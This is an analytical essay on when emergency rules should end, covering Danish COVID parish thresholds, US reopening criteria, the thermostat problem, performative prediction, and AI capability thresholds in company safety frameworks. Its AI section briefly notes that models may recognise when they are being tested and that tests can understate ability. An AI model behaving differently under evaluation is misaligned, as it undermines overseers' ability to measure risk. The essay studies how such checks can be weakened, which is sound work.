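At least three of these closures, in Assens, Fredens and Skjoldhøj, ended only because the rules had changed. Fewer than seven days had passed since those parishes reached the old thresholds. Skjoldhøj, in the city of Aarhus, reached them on April 28, closed on April 29 and reopened on April 30. The other four might have qualified to reopen under the old rules by then.

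The authorities were more careful on May 28. A closed parish could reopen only if it had been below the new, higher thresholds for seven days, counting days before the change. Frederiks in Copenhagen and Vor Frelser in Aalborg both reached the old thresholds on May 24. Frederiks reopened on May 28, presumably because it had never reached the new ones, while Vor Frelser was still closed on June 7.

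The largest increase came in July, and the official reason was vaccination. The health ministry said most older and vulnerable people were fully vaccinated, and Statens Serum Institut judged the higher limit justifiable, according to The Copenhagen Post. Denmark had 51 COVID-19 patients in hospital at the time. Søren Brostrøm, director of the health authority, used the same argument when new school guidelines came out in August. "We are raising the threshold without letting go of the reins," he said, according to The Local (2021).

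Simple arithmetic supports the principle. If the purpose of a case threshold is to limit hospital admissions, it should rise as the share of cases that lead to admission falls:

c₂ = c₁ · h₁ / h₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the old and new thresholds, and h₁ and h₂ are the shares of cases that end in hospital before and after the change. At a share of 5%, 400 cases produce 20 admissions. If vaccination cuts the share to 2%, 1,000 cases produce 20. The Danish increase from 400 to 1,000 would therefore keep admissions constant if the share had fallen by 60%.

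The actual loosening was greater than that, because Danes were taking fewer tests. Espenhain and colleagues report that testing fell from about 20,000 a week per 100,000 people in the spring to between 7,000 and 10,000 from June. With the institute's exponent of 0.55 for the effect of extra tests, an outbreak with 1,000 detected cases at 8,500 tests would have had about 1,600 at the spring level. The new threshold allowed about four times as much infection as the original one, so the risk of hospitalization per infection would have to fall by three-quarters to keep admissions the same. That is plausible once the oldest people are vaccinated. Others can check this if the authority publishes its estimates of h₁ and h₂ with the new threshold.

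Politics affected the timing. The Copenhagen Post describes days of criticism from opposition and allied parties, which argued that hospitals were no longer at risk of overload. At the time, several parishes, including some in Copenhagen and Aarhus, were about to close. The new limits took effect on the day they were announced and probably prevented several closures.

How much protection Denmark gave up depends on how well the closures worked. Espenhain and colleagues measured a small effect. Græsbøll, Eriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Digital twin simulation modelling*, estimated that hospital admissions in the first half of 2021 would have been 50% higher without local lockdowns. That estimate is probably too high, because they modelled a local lockdown as similar to the strict national lockdown of that January, which went much further than closing a parish's schools and sports halls.

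The automatic closures expired on September 1. When infections rose in the autumn, the government lowered the parish limit from 1,000 to 800 and the municipal limit from 500 to 400, although 17 municipalities were likely to exceed the new limits immediately. The Local reported that exceeding a limit now triggered much milder measures, such as keeping pupils with their own class and cancelling large school events. A parish with 900 cases would have kept its schools open under either limit, though in the autumn it also had to take precautions. The thresholds alone do not show how strict the rules were.

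### States that reopened without meeting the criteria

A rule owner can ignore a threshold without amending it. Tolbert and colleagues found that most US states that had begun to reopen by early May 2020 did not meet the White House criteria.

Galarraga, Popovsky and colleagues tried to measure the consequences in *Effects of Varying Approaches to Lifting COVID-19 Pandemic Restrictions*, which covered all 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico from March 8 to July 4, 2020. They classed a state as adherent if its cases, test positivity and hospital occupancy met the criteria when it reopened, and if it lifted restrictions no faster than the CDC advised. They classed a state as non-adherent if it met neither condition. They then compared how each group's figures changed after reopening, adjusting for population density and mask rules.

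After the first phase of reopening, adherence was associated with 94 fewer new cases a day per million people, 35 fewer hospitalizations and 3.6 fewer deaths. After the second phase, the differences were 94, 14 and 2.5.

These estimates are probably too large. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel paths if they had reopened in the same way. But the criteria select states where cases have already been falling for 14 days, and a shrinking epidemic tends to keep shrinking for a while.

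The size of the result points to the same problem. Adherent states had about 67 daily cases per million when they began to reopen, so their rate could not have fallen by 94 after that. Cases in the non-adherent states stayed fairly level after the first phase. Some of the measured difference must therefore have another source, most likely declines in the adherent states before they reopened.

The study also combines two kinds of adherence: following the advice on distancing and meeting the numerical criteria. When Galarraga and colleagues looked at states that had followed only part of the guidance, distancing seemed to matter more in the first phase and the numerical criteria more in the second. They acknowledge that some adherent states were stricter than the CDC advised, which may account for part of the benefit. States that ignored the criteria did worse, but it is unclear how much of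 that was due to ignoring them.

Ignoring a threshold has one advantage for the public over amending it, which is that the failure stays visible. Outsiders could count the states that had reopened while failing the published criteria. If those states had loosened the criteria first, they would all have passed.

### Telling a justified revision from a convenient one

Timing is the easiest thing to check. A change made just before the metric crosses the threshold is suspicious, especially if it takes effect at once. But timing alone proves little, since officials often look closely at a threshold only when it is about to matter. They can remove much of the doubt by announcing the change well ahead, as California did when it tied a looser case limit to a future number of vaccinations.

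A revision also needs evidence that the rule owner did not have when it set the threshold and that changes what the number means. The evidence should support the size of the revision as well as its direction. Vaccination meets this standard because anyone can estimate its effect on hospital admissions.

When the rule owner's interest is known, a revision that goes against it is more credible than one that serves it. Another check is whether the stated reason would also justify a change that the rule owner did not make. The Biden administration said that a short-term fall in encounters could mislead. A short-term rise can mislead too, but a single seven-day average of 2,500 was still enough to restart the suspension. Someone concerned only with temporary swings and the disruption of switching would have lengthened both the test for ending the suspension and the test for restarting it. Someone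 more worried about a surge than about an unnecessary suspension might lengthen only the first, but should then give that as the reason.

Finally, the rule owner can keep publishing the reading under the old definition alongside the new one, with both thresholds. This takes almost no extra work and lets everyone see which decisions depend on the revision.

| Test | US border, September 2024 | Denmark, July 2021 | West Virginia, September 2020 |
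|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Reading about 20% above the threshold, after a steep fall | Several parishes about to close | Five counties could open schools the next morning |
| New evidence | Some for the longer test, little for counting more children | Strong: most vulnerable people vaccinated | Testing had fallen, which supports adding positivity but not a higher case limit |
| Direction | Both changes prolonged the suspension | Looser, as in April and May; partly reversed in the autumn | Both changes made it easier to open schools |
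| Old and new readings | Public monthly totals; press relied on internal figures for the seven-day average | Daily figures for every parish, so anyone could apply the old limits | Harvard's map still showed the original scale |

West Virginia's revision has the weakest justification. The fall in testing was a good reason to add test positivity as a measure, but not to raise the case limit or to give every county the better of its two colours.

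The border amendment's longer test was defensible and would have attracted little suspicion in the original proclamation. There was less new evidence for counting more children, and both changes made the suspension harder to end when it was already close to ending. Judging by the December figures, it would probably have ended under Biden without them.

Denmark's July increase was justified on its merits, although the government could have avoided appearing to give in to pressure by tying the increase to vaccination rates in the spring. The April 30 waiver of the seven-day requirement is harder to defend. A lower risk of serious illness can justify a higher limit, but it does not make a single day's reading in a small parish more reliable. The authorities restored the requirement four weeks later.

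## Readings taken while the emergency measure is in force

An end condition can fail even when nobody falsifies the data or changes the definition or threshold. If an emergency measure works, it lowers the indicator that decides when it ends. A low reading may therefore mean that the danger has passed, or only that the measure is holding the number down. The US asylum suspension had this problem because it was supposed to reduce the same crossings that determined when it would end. Most pandemic restrictions had it too. *Impacts of Reopening and the Lifting of COVID 19 Restrictions*, a May 2021 briefing note, found that case rates were still the main factor in most countries' decisions to lift restrictions.

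### One reading with two explanations

Suppose that under restrictions each infected person infects 0.8 others on average. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R. Suppose also that one round of infections leads to the next in five days, the generation time. Cases then halve about every 16 days, and the restrictions end when cases reach 50 a day. If R without restrictions is 1.4, the daily number t days later is:

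cases = 50 · 1.4^(t/5)

Cases double about every ten days and pass 200 after three weeks.

The decline before lifting gives no warning of this. If the restrictions cut transmission by a share s, the two values of R are related by:

R without = R with / (1 − s)

If s is 43%, an R of 0.8 under restrictions becomes 1.4 without them. If s is only 10%, it becomes 0.89, and cases keep falling after the restrictions end, from 50 to about 30 in three weeks. Both epidemics produce the same figures until the restrictions end, so nobody can work out s from those figures alone.

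A lower threshold doesn't solve the problem. Waiting for cases to fall from 50 to 25 requires another 16 days of restrictions, but adds only ten days to the time between lifting them and the return to 200 cases.

### The thermostat argument

Economists know a version of this problem as Milton Friedman's thermostat. In *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003), a newspaper column, Friedman compared US inflation to the temperature of a room that had no thermostat before the mid-1980s and a fairly good one afterwards. The velocity of money (how often each dollar is spent) rose to nearly 20% above its trend by 1997 and then fell back. The Federal Reserve offset this by holding money growth to 3.2% a year during the rise and letting it reach 7.5% during the fall, and inflation stayed low throughout. Someone who looked only at money and prices could wrongly conclude that printing money has no effect on inflation.

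Friedman meant to praise the central bank. Another economist, Nick Rowe, explained how such data can mislead people who try to learn from it. *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation* quotes his example of a house with a good thermostat. The house burns more oil when it is cold outside, but the inside temperature doesn't vary with the oil burned or the outside temperature. Observers conclude that the furnace has no effect on the inside temperature, and they switch it off. The American Prospect quoted another version, in which a skilled driver keeps a car at a constant speed over hills. A passenger who knows nothing about cars sees the pedal move and the speed stay the same.

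A little algebra shows what happens. In a house with air conditioning during a heat wave:

indoor = outdoor − cooling + u

cooling = outdoor − target + v

Here u is random fluctuation and v is error in adjusting the machine. Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

indoor = target − v + u

The outdoor temperature no longer appears in the equation for indoor temperature, so a resident who checks only the indoor thermometer can't tell whether the heat wave is over. The smaller the errors v, the weaker the observed correlation between cooling and indoor temperature.

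Using a similar model, the statistician Cosma Shalizi showed in *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) that as long as control is imperfect, ordinary regression can recover the effects of both the outdoor temperature and the cooling from records of the two. Rowe had argued that a clumsy driver does not help, because the data then reveal only the driver's errors of judgement. They reach different conclusions because Shalizi assumes the errors are random, while Rowe's driver may press the pedal too lightly on exactly the steepest hills. Epidemics are harder to analyse than either example, because the equivalent of the outdoor temperature is R without restrictions, which nobody can record while the restrictions are in force.

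### Imperial College's on and off triggers

One of the most influential studies of the pandemic assumed from the start that a low reading would not mean the epidemic was over. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), known as Report 9, simulated the epidemic in Great Britain and the United States. Imperial College London published it on March 16, 2020.

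They tested a pair of triggers based on the number of COVID-19 patients newly diagnosed in intensive care each week. They chose this measure because testing was most complete for the sickest patients. When the number exceeded an "on" threshold, the whole population had to practise social distancing, and schools and universities closed. When it fell below a lower "off" threshold, these measures stopped, but people with symptoms still isolated and their households still quarantined. In the main illustration, the thresholds were 100 and 50, and the switchable measures were in force about two-thirds of the time.

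The table gives results for Great Britain over two years with an "on" threshold of 100 and an "off" threshold of 25. R0 is the reproduction number at the start of an epidemic, when nobody is immune or taking precautions.

| R0 | Share of time in force | Deaths with the triggers | Deaths with no measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 61% | 8,300 | 410,000 |
| 2.2 | 66% | 10,000 | 460,000 |
| 2.4 | 77% | 13,000 | 510,000 |
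| 2.6 | 84% | 16,000 | 550,000 |

The choice of "off" threshold did not affect the share of time in force. The simple example above shows why. If cases grow at an R of 1.4 without restrictions and shrink at 0.8 with them, the share of time that restrictions are needed is:

ln 1.4 / (ln 1.4 − ln 0.8) ≈ 0.60

The formula does not include a threshold. A lower "off" threshold lengthens both the periods of restrictions and the breaks between them, but it saves lives because the epidemic spends more time at a low level. With an R0 of 2.4 and an "on" threshold of 400, Ferguson and colleagues estimated 39,000 deaths if the measures stopped at 100 and 51,000 if they stopped at 300.

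In this scheme, "off" is a pause. The emergency would end with a vaccine, and intensive care figures could not show when one was available. Ferguson and colleagues also found that the better a strategy suppressed the first epidemic, the larger the next one would be without vaccination, because fewer people would have become immune. Low readings are therefore most misleading when the measure is most effective. The researchers cited American cities that controlled influenza with early restrictions in 1918 but saw transmission rebound once the restrictions ended.

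Hospital data make the rebound harder to detect early because a change in the rules takes two to three weeks to show up in them, and at an R of 1.4 infections quadruple in three weeks. The real rebound might be slower than the simulated one, since people tend to take more care when they hear that cases are rising. Ferguson and colleagues considered such spontaneous changes in behavior highly likely.

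### Denmark with fewer tests and no local lockdowns

A simulation can also estimate what the readings would have been without a measure. Græsbøll and colleagues did this for Denmark from January 11 to June 30, 2021, using a synthetic population that matched the real one by age, home parish and vaccination group. They simulated the period without local lockdowns, with a tenth of the tests (about the normal level for an EU country), or with both changes. The table compares the median of 100 runs with what actually happened. A lockdown day is equivalent to one day of the strict national lockdown of January 2021.

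| Scenario | Extra hospital admissions per million people | Change in admissions | Extra lockdown days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass testing, no local lockdowns | 470 | +50% | −2.6 |
| Limited testing, local lockdowns | 1,400 | +150% | 21 |
| Limited testing, no local lockdowns | 10,000 | +1,100% | −2.6 |

Each measure partly hid the importance of the other. Removing local lockdowns added about 500 admissions per million with mass testing in place, but about 8,600 with limited testing. A government that dropped local lockdowns first and saw a modest increase would not have expected the much larger one that followed when it cut back testing.

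The scenario with limited testing and local lockdowns also behaves like Rowe's thermostat. Hospital admissions levelled off only because lockdowns had spread across the country. In the simulation, contacts between people on April 15 were at 65% of their mid-June level, compared with 76% in reality. At the end of April many of the simulated lockdowns ended, almost entirely because Denmark had raised its thresholds. Admissions then rose, and lockdowns returned to a large part of the country.

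The 1,100% figure is unrealistic as a forecast because it exceeds what Danish hospitals could have handled, and Græsbøll and colleagues accept that the government would have stopped reopening long before that point. They also assumed that everyone who tested positive isolated completely, which makes mass testing look more effective, and that local lockdowns affected all age groups equally, although the real ones mainly affected children and younger people. The interaction between the two measures is more believable than the size of either effect.

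### Forecasts that hold only under the rule

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general machine learning theory of "performative" predictions, which influence the outcome when someone acts on them. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

A model has parameters θ, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when people act on its predictions. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures the model's error on a data point Z. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

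PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces:

θ_PS = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

Retraining a stable model on new data returns the same model, but this check uses only data collected while the model is in use.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the chance of heads is 70% if nobody acts on a prediction. If people do act on it, the chance rises by one percentage point for every five points the prediction is above 50%. A prediction of 75% is stable because it raises the true chance to exactly 75%. A forecaster could check it against thousands of tosses and find it perfectly calibrated, but if people stopped acting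 on it, heads would come up only 70% of the time. A forecast of 83% would have a slightly lower average squared error than the stable one, because it pushes the true chance up to about 77% and makes the coin more predictable.

An epidemic forecast can fail in the same way, by a much larger margin. Suppose a health agency uses a forecast to decide whether to keep restrictions, and refits it every week while they last. In the example with an R of 0.8, each week's cases are 73% of the previous week's, so the agency finds the same ratio at every refit and its weekly predictions are correct. When cases reach 50 a day, it forecasts 37 a day one week later and lifts the restrictions, but the actual number is 80 a day.

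Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining converges to a stable model, and that stable and optimal models are close to each other. One condition is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. A trigger can violate this condition. If the threshold is 50, for example, a forecast of 51 keeps the restrictions and a forecast of 49 removes them, which can change the data substantially.

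*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes settings in which stability is "a vacuous guarantee of performance", and gives an example in which the usual methods settle on the model with the highest performative risk. Finding stable models is still a central aim of the field, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, treats it as the first goal for algorithms. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes even when no practical test can distinguish its forecasts from those outcomes. A good record under the emergency rules is therefore little evidence of what will happen without them.

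### Lifting in stages

The most direct way to learn what effect a measure is having is to remove part of it and wait, as England did in 2021. The UK government's *COVID-19 Response − Spring 2021* (2021) set out four steps at least five weeks apart, which allowed four weeks for the effects to appear in the data and one week's notice to the public. Before each step, ministers would apply four tests, none of which had a numerical threshold. They would check that vaccination was on schedule, that vaccines were preventing hospitalizations and deaths, that infections did not threaten to overwhelm hospitals, and that no new variant had changed the risks.

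Suppose an authority lifts restrictions in four steps that each raise R by about 15%, taking it from 0.8 to 1.4. After the first step, R is 0.92 and daily cases fall from 50 to 28 in five weeks. After the second, R is 1.06 and cases rise to about 40 over the next five weeks. The authority now knows that a third step would make cases rise faster, and cases are still below the original threshold. If it had lifted everything at once, daily cases would have passed 5,000 by the end of the same ten weeks, assuming people did not change their behaviour and few became immune.

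England's plan made it harder than necessary to measure the effect of each easing step. Schools reopened on March 8 and outdoor gatherings were due to resume on March 29, three weeks later, so the effects of the two changes overlapped. The government also eased restrictions across the whole country at once, on the grounds that the virus had spread fairly evenly, which left no region for comparison. Vaccination was also reducing R at the time.

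The estimates were also imprecise. Using data up to April 30, SPI-M-O, a group of modellers that advised the government, put R in England between 0.8 and 1.0. It warned that the data lagged by two to three weeks and did not fully reflect the return to school after Easter. If a further easing of restrictions had raised R by 15%, the range would have been 0.92 to 1.15, which could mean either a continued decline or a new wave. Seasonal changes in transmission add to the uncertainty. One of the modelling teams assumed that transmission was 10% lower in August than in February. Under that assumption, an R of 0.95 in August would rise to about 1.06 by February.

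### Comparing people and places

*Covid-19 transmission in fitness centers in Norway* (Helsingen, Løberg and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial of reopening gyms. For about three weeks, researchers gave 1,896 members of five Oslo gyms access and kept 1,868 others out, while every other gym in the country stayed closed. After two weeks, one of the 3,016 people who returned a test was positive. That person had been allowed to train but had not visited the gym before the day of the test.

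Valberg, Gran and colleagues (2022), in *Letter to the editor regarding “Covid-19 transmission in fitness centers in Norway”*, objected that randomization has little value when hardly anyone is infectious, and that the trial's result does not apply to periods with more infection. Oslo's case counts support the objection. The city recorded 105 new cases among about 690,000 people in the first two weeks, and at that rate 1,900 people would produce 0.3 cases. Helsingen, Løberg and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to: Letter to the Editor*, agreed that incidence was low and pointed out that researchers cannot control it. The trial showed that gyms were safe while the virus was rare, but did not show whether they would help it spread once it became common.

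Later antibody tests found past infections in 0.8% of the people with gym access and 2.4% of those without. Gym access is unlikely to have protected people from infection, and the groups tested may have differed from the start. A larger share of the group with access had returned the first test, and the researchers had not tested either group for antibodies beforehand.

Where authorities lift a measure at different times, researchers can compare places without a trial. *Impact of lifting school mask mandates on community SARS-CoV-2 cases* (Ertem, Danesharasteh and colleagues, 2025) covered 3,970 US school districts that relaxed mask rules on different dates in the 2021–22 school year. It found no consistent change in cases in the surrounding counties. Hospitalizations rose by at most 1.91 per million residents six to eight weeks after the change, and deaths by at most 0.62 per million after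 four to seven weeks. A second method showed no difference.

Deaths from an infection usually follow hospital admissions, so the reverse order here makes it doubtful that the mask rules caused both increases. If the hospital effect was real, though, a four-week wait like England's would have been too short to detect it.

Comparisons between whole countries are rougher. For Sweden, which had no lockdown in spring 2020, *Assessing alternative indicators for Covid-19 policy evaluation, with a counterfactual for Sweden* built a "synthetic Sweden" from countries that did. It estimated that a lockdown would have reduced deaths by 40% by May 17 and infections by 61%. An earlier study had estimated reductions of 34% and 48%. Both studies found that a lockdown would have helped, but any error in matching Sweden to other countries would affect both.

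### Measuring how many people can still catch the disease

Authorities can also look for an indicator of the underlying danger that the measure does not push down. In an epidemic, the obvious one is the share of people who are still susceptible. If immunity is the only thing that has changed since the start, R without restrictions is:

R without = R0 · (1 − immune share)

With an R0 of 2.4, 58% of people must be immune before R falls below 1. *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence in Barcelona and Catalonia (Spain) after the 2020 lockdown* reports that a national survey in Spain found antibodies in about 5% of the population after the first wave in 2020. Immunity in 5% of people lowers R only from 2.4 to 2.3. Spain was therefore still vulnerable to another wave that summer, whatever threshold its low case numbers had passed.

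Antibody surveys have their own errors. *Seroprevalence of IgG antibodies against SARS-CoV-2*, a Belgian study, found that the share of people with antibodies rose from 1.8% to 5.3% over three weeks of lockdown but later declined. The decline would imply a negative number of new infections, so antibodies had probably faded in some people, who may still have had some protection. Results also vary by area, and in July 2020 the Catalan researchers found antibodies in 11.7% of people in Barcelona province but 2.5% in Tarragona. But even large errors would not turn 5% into 58%. Vaccination records are better still, and the first two of England's four tests relied on evidence about vaccines, which a lockdown could not make look good.

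### Keeping a measure because the number fell

The opposite mistake is to credit the whole decline to the measure and keep it for that reason. If the true effect of the restrictions is 10% but officials believe it is 43%, they will keep the restrictions in place because they expect cases to surge without them. Cases keep falling, which seems to confirm their belief. Officials who lift a measure too early see a rebound within weeks, but an unnecessary measure can continue indefinitely without producing any evidence that it is unnecessary.

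In 2020 members of the Imperial College team estimated that government measures had averted 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries, and that lockdowns had reduced transmission by 81%. According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state reportedly used the study in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives. That number is hard to believe because Report 9's fatality rate for Britain, 0.9% of infections, would imply about 104,000 deaths even if all 11.5 million Belgians had caught the virus, although Belgium's rate may have been somewhat higher.

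The study's method also tended to credit the measures. *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* explains that the study's model allowed R to change only on the dates when governments introduced a measure, and was weighted towards a few large changes rather than several small ones. If people had gradually started staying at home on their own, the model would have attributed the effect to a government measure. The paper's own reconstruction from UK deaths suggested that infections were already falling before the lockdown.

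*Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* found that R was significantly above 1 before the lockdown in 15 of 19 European countries, so lockdowns may still have helped to bring cases down there. In Denmark and Germany, however, R was already below 1, and cases would have started to fall without a lockdown as long as people kept up their existing precautions. Similarly, cases in Danish parishes a year later usually peaked before the local closures began.

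## Capability thresholds and incident counts for AI

AI companies set capability thresholds for their own models. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which stricter rules apply, for example when a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Once tests suggest that a model has reached the threshold, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or better protection against theft of the model.

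A rule triggered by an AI capability threshold can't end the way the pandemic rules did. A closed parish could reopen when infections fell, but a model that can plan a cyberattack in March can still do it in June, and its successor will probably be better at it. If the rule ended only when the measured capability fell below the threshold, it would hardly ever end. To relax the safeguards or lift a halt, a company or government has to rely on something else, such as better safeguards, new evidence that the model is less dangerous than it seemed, or a fixed waiting period.

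### When company rules tighten and when they relax

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared 12 companies' safety policies in 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development, according to Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Their own comparison covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose thresholds for cyberattacks differ widely:

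- OpenAI's "High" level applies to a model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.
- OpenAI's "Critical" level applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.
- Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a model helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".
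- Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold describes how much harm the model would add. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

A halt needs an end condition that can be met. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes one borrowed from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The company sets one threshold for a risk indicator, such as a model's score on a test of weapons knowledge, and another for a control indicator, such as the share of dangerous requests that its filters block. If the model reaches the risk threshold but its safeguards fall short of the control threshold, the company pauses until they reach it. The company can meet this condition because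 safeguards can improve even though the model's ability doesn't decline.

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 AI companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria and found a median of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and it was unclear who would make the final decision.

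Some company documents say when rules relax, but they give no numbers. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 as a precaution and said it might remove or adjust them if further study showed that the model had not crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 allowed for pausing development until adequate safeguards were ready. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported test results that support OpenAI's Critical rating for two of its models. Each of the three companies judges for itself whether its condition has been met.

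OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, whether or not OpenAI's own model has become safer. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

### Training compute

Lawmakers mostly rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25. A developer knows this number before training starts, an auditor can check it against electricity bills and chip records, and a model's poor answers on a test don't lower it.

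But the link between compute and ability weakens as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If a certain ability takes C₀ operations today, then t months from now it takes:

C(t) = C₀ · 2^(−t/8)

After two years, an ability that once took 10^26 operations takes 1.25 × 10^25. A model with that ability would then be well below California's threshold and only just above the European one. This can happen without any gaming, but a developer close to the limit also has a reason to use less compute in training and more when the model answers questions, which can improve results without counting towards the total. The California Assembly analysis of SB 53 anticipated that definitions would become outdated, and notes that the state's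 Department of Technology may advise lawmakers on which developers the law should cover.

### Test scores and estimated harm

Tests measure ability more directly. One that Anterola and colleagues use as evidence is a simulated corporate network that an AI agent has to attack in 32 steps. An attack of this kind succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the probability of success is a product:

P = p₁ · p₂ · … · p₃₂

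Each p is the chance of completing a step after completing all the earlier ones. Raising every p from 0.95 to 0.98 raises the share of attacks the agent completes from 19% to 52%. A small error in measuring each p therefore produces a large error in the estimated share of attacks completed.

Tests often underestimate a model's ability because it performs at its best only with suitable tools, enough time and good instructions. A model might score 19% when evaluators do this poorly, though skilled criminals could bring it to 52%. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will also fail a test of dangerous knowledge even if it has the knowledge. Some models also recognise when they are being tested.

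Commercial benchmarks tend to overstate ability. A company that wants to advertise a high score may train its model on similar questions, which raises the score faster than the underlying ability. On a test that triggers costly safeguards, the same company benefits from a low score. A regulator who uses one combined index of ability for both purposes could get a reading that is too high or too low, depending on which incentive is stronger.

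Anterola and colleagues propose turning test results into expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year (N), the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the damage per success (h). The harm due to AI is the difference between the result with AI and the result without it:

ΔH = N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $1 million of damage with each success, for a total of $200 million. If an AI model raises the attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3%, the damage rises by $250 million to $450 million. The researchers then multiply the increase by a factor for how widely the model is available, which is 1 for public access through the developer's servers. The added harm falls to $75 million if the factor is 0.3 for access limited to vetted customers, and rises to $500 million if it is 2 for a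 model that anyone can download. Under a limit of $100 million, the company could comply by restricting access to vetted customers, without changing the model. The factor is useful because it gives the company a way to meet an end condition.

However, the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Anterola and colleagues describe their attack volumes, success rates and access factors as illustrative, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to set any figure. Their baseline for cybercrime is also uncertain. They use an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion. A threshold set at a 1% increase would be $5 billion using the worldwide estimate and $166 million using the FBI figure. A company that could choose the baseline might therefore stay below the threshold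 without disputing the test results.

### Judgement and the speed of progress

For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues suggest a threshold based on the rate of progress instead of harm. An auditor would measure how fast models improve, establish the normal trend and check whether a new model breaks it. Such a break may already have happened. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

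A baseline that moves with an acceleration in progress can hide it. If progress speeds up by 6% every month, it is twice as fast after a year, but an auditor who compares it only with the average of the previous three months sees an increase of about 12%. OpenAI's 2025 framework avoids this problem for its highest level of AI self-improvement by using the pace of progress in 2024 as a fixed baseline.

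Experts have to make the final decision under all of these rules. They can notice that a test was badly run or that a new hacking tool makes an old model more dangerous. But company experts work for a party that the rules bind, and outsiders cannot show that those experts were wrong when the standard is a phrase like "severe harm".

### How companies have revised their thresholds

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed the ability to automate sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible serious risk, but said that the exact threshold and the necessary safeguards were not yet clear. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic still tests for the ability, but the policy no longer commits the company to act on the result.

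The same version also dropped a broader pledge, made in 2023, to stop training more capable models if Anthropic's safeguards could not keep up. According to TIME's February 2026 report on the change, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors continued. Anthropic describes safety in its own documents as "a collective action problem".

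That argument has some force, since a halt by the most careful company could leave the lead to less careful ones. But it offers no new evidence about how dangerous the models are, and it would justify almost any loosening as long as one competitor was careless. Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could weaken standards for everyone. Suppose two companies each allow themselves 10% more risk than the other's latest level. The accepted risk rises 21% each time both revise their policies, and more than doubles after four such rounds. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective would prevent this if the company kept it.

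Other revisions have both removed and added risks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and said it would address persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Both changes may be reasonable, but Stelling and colleagues point out that, without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate update from a weaker commitment.

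### Proposals to slow or halt development

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded in August with four options for domestic regulation. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes these options as tentative.

The simplest emergency measure is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models. The government could, for example, require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers, which would leave none for training. The pause would last until the government had rules in place for resuming training, so its end would depend on how quickly the government prepared, not on a metric. A government that never built the capacity to supervise training would never meet this condition, though it could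 also declare itself ready at any time.

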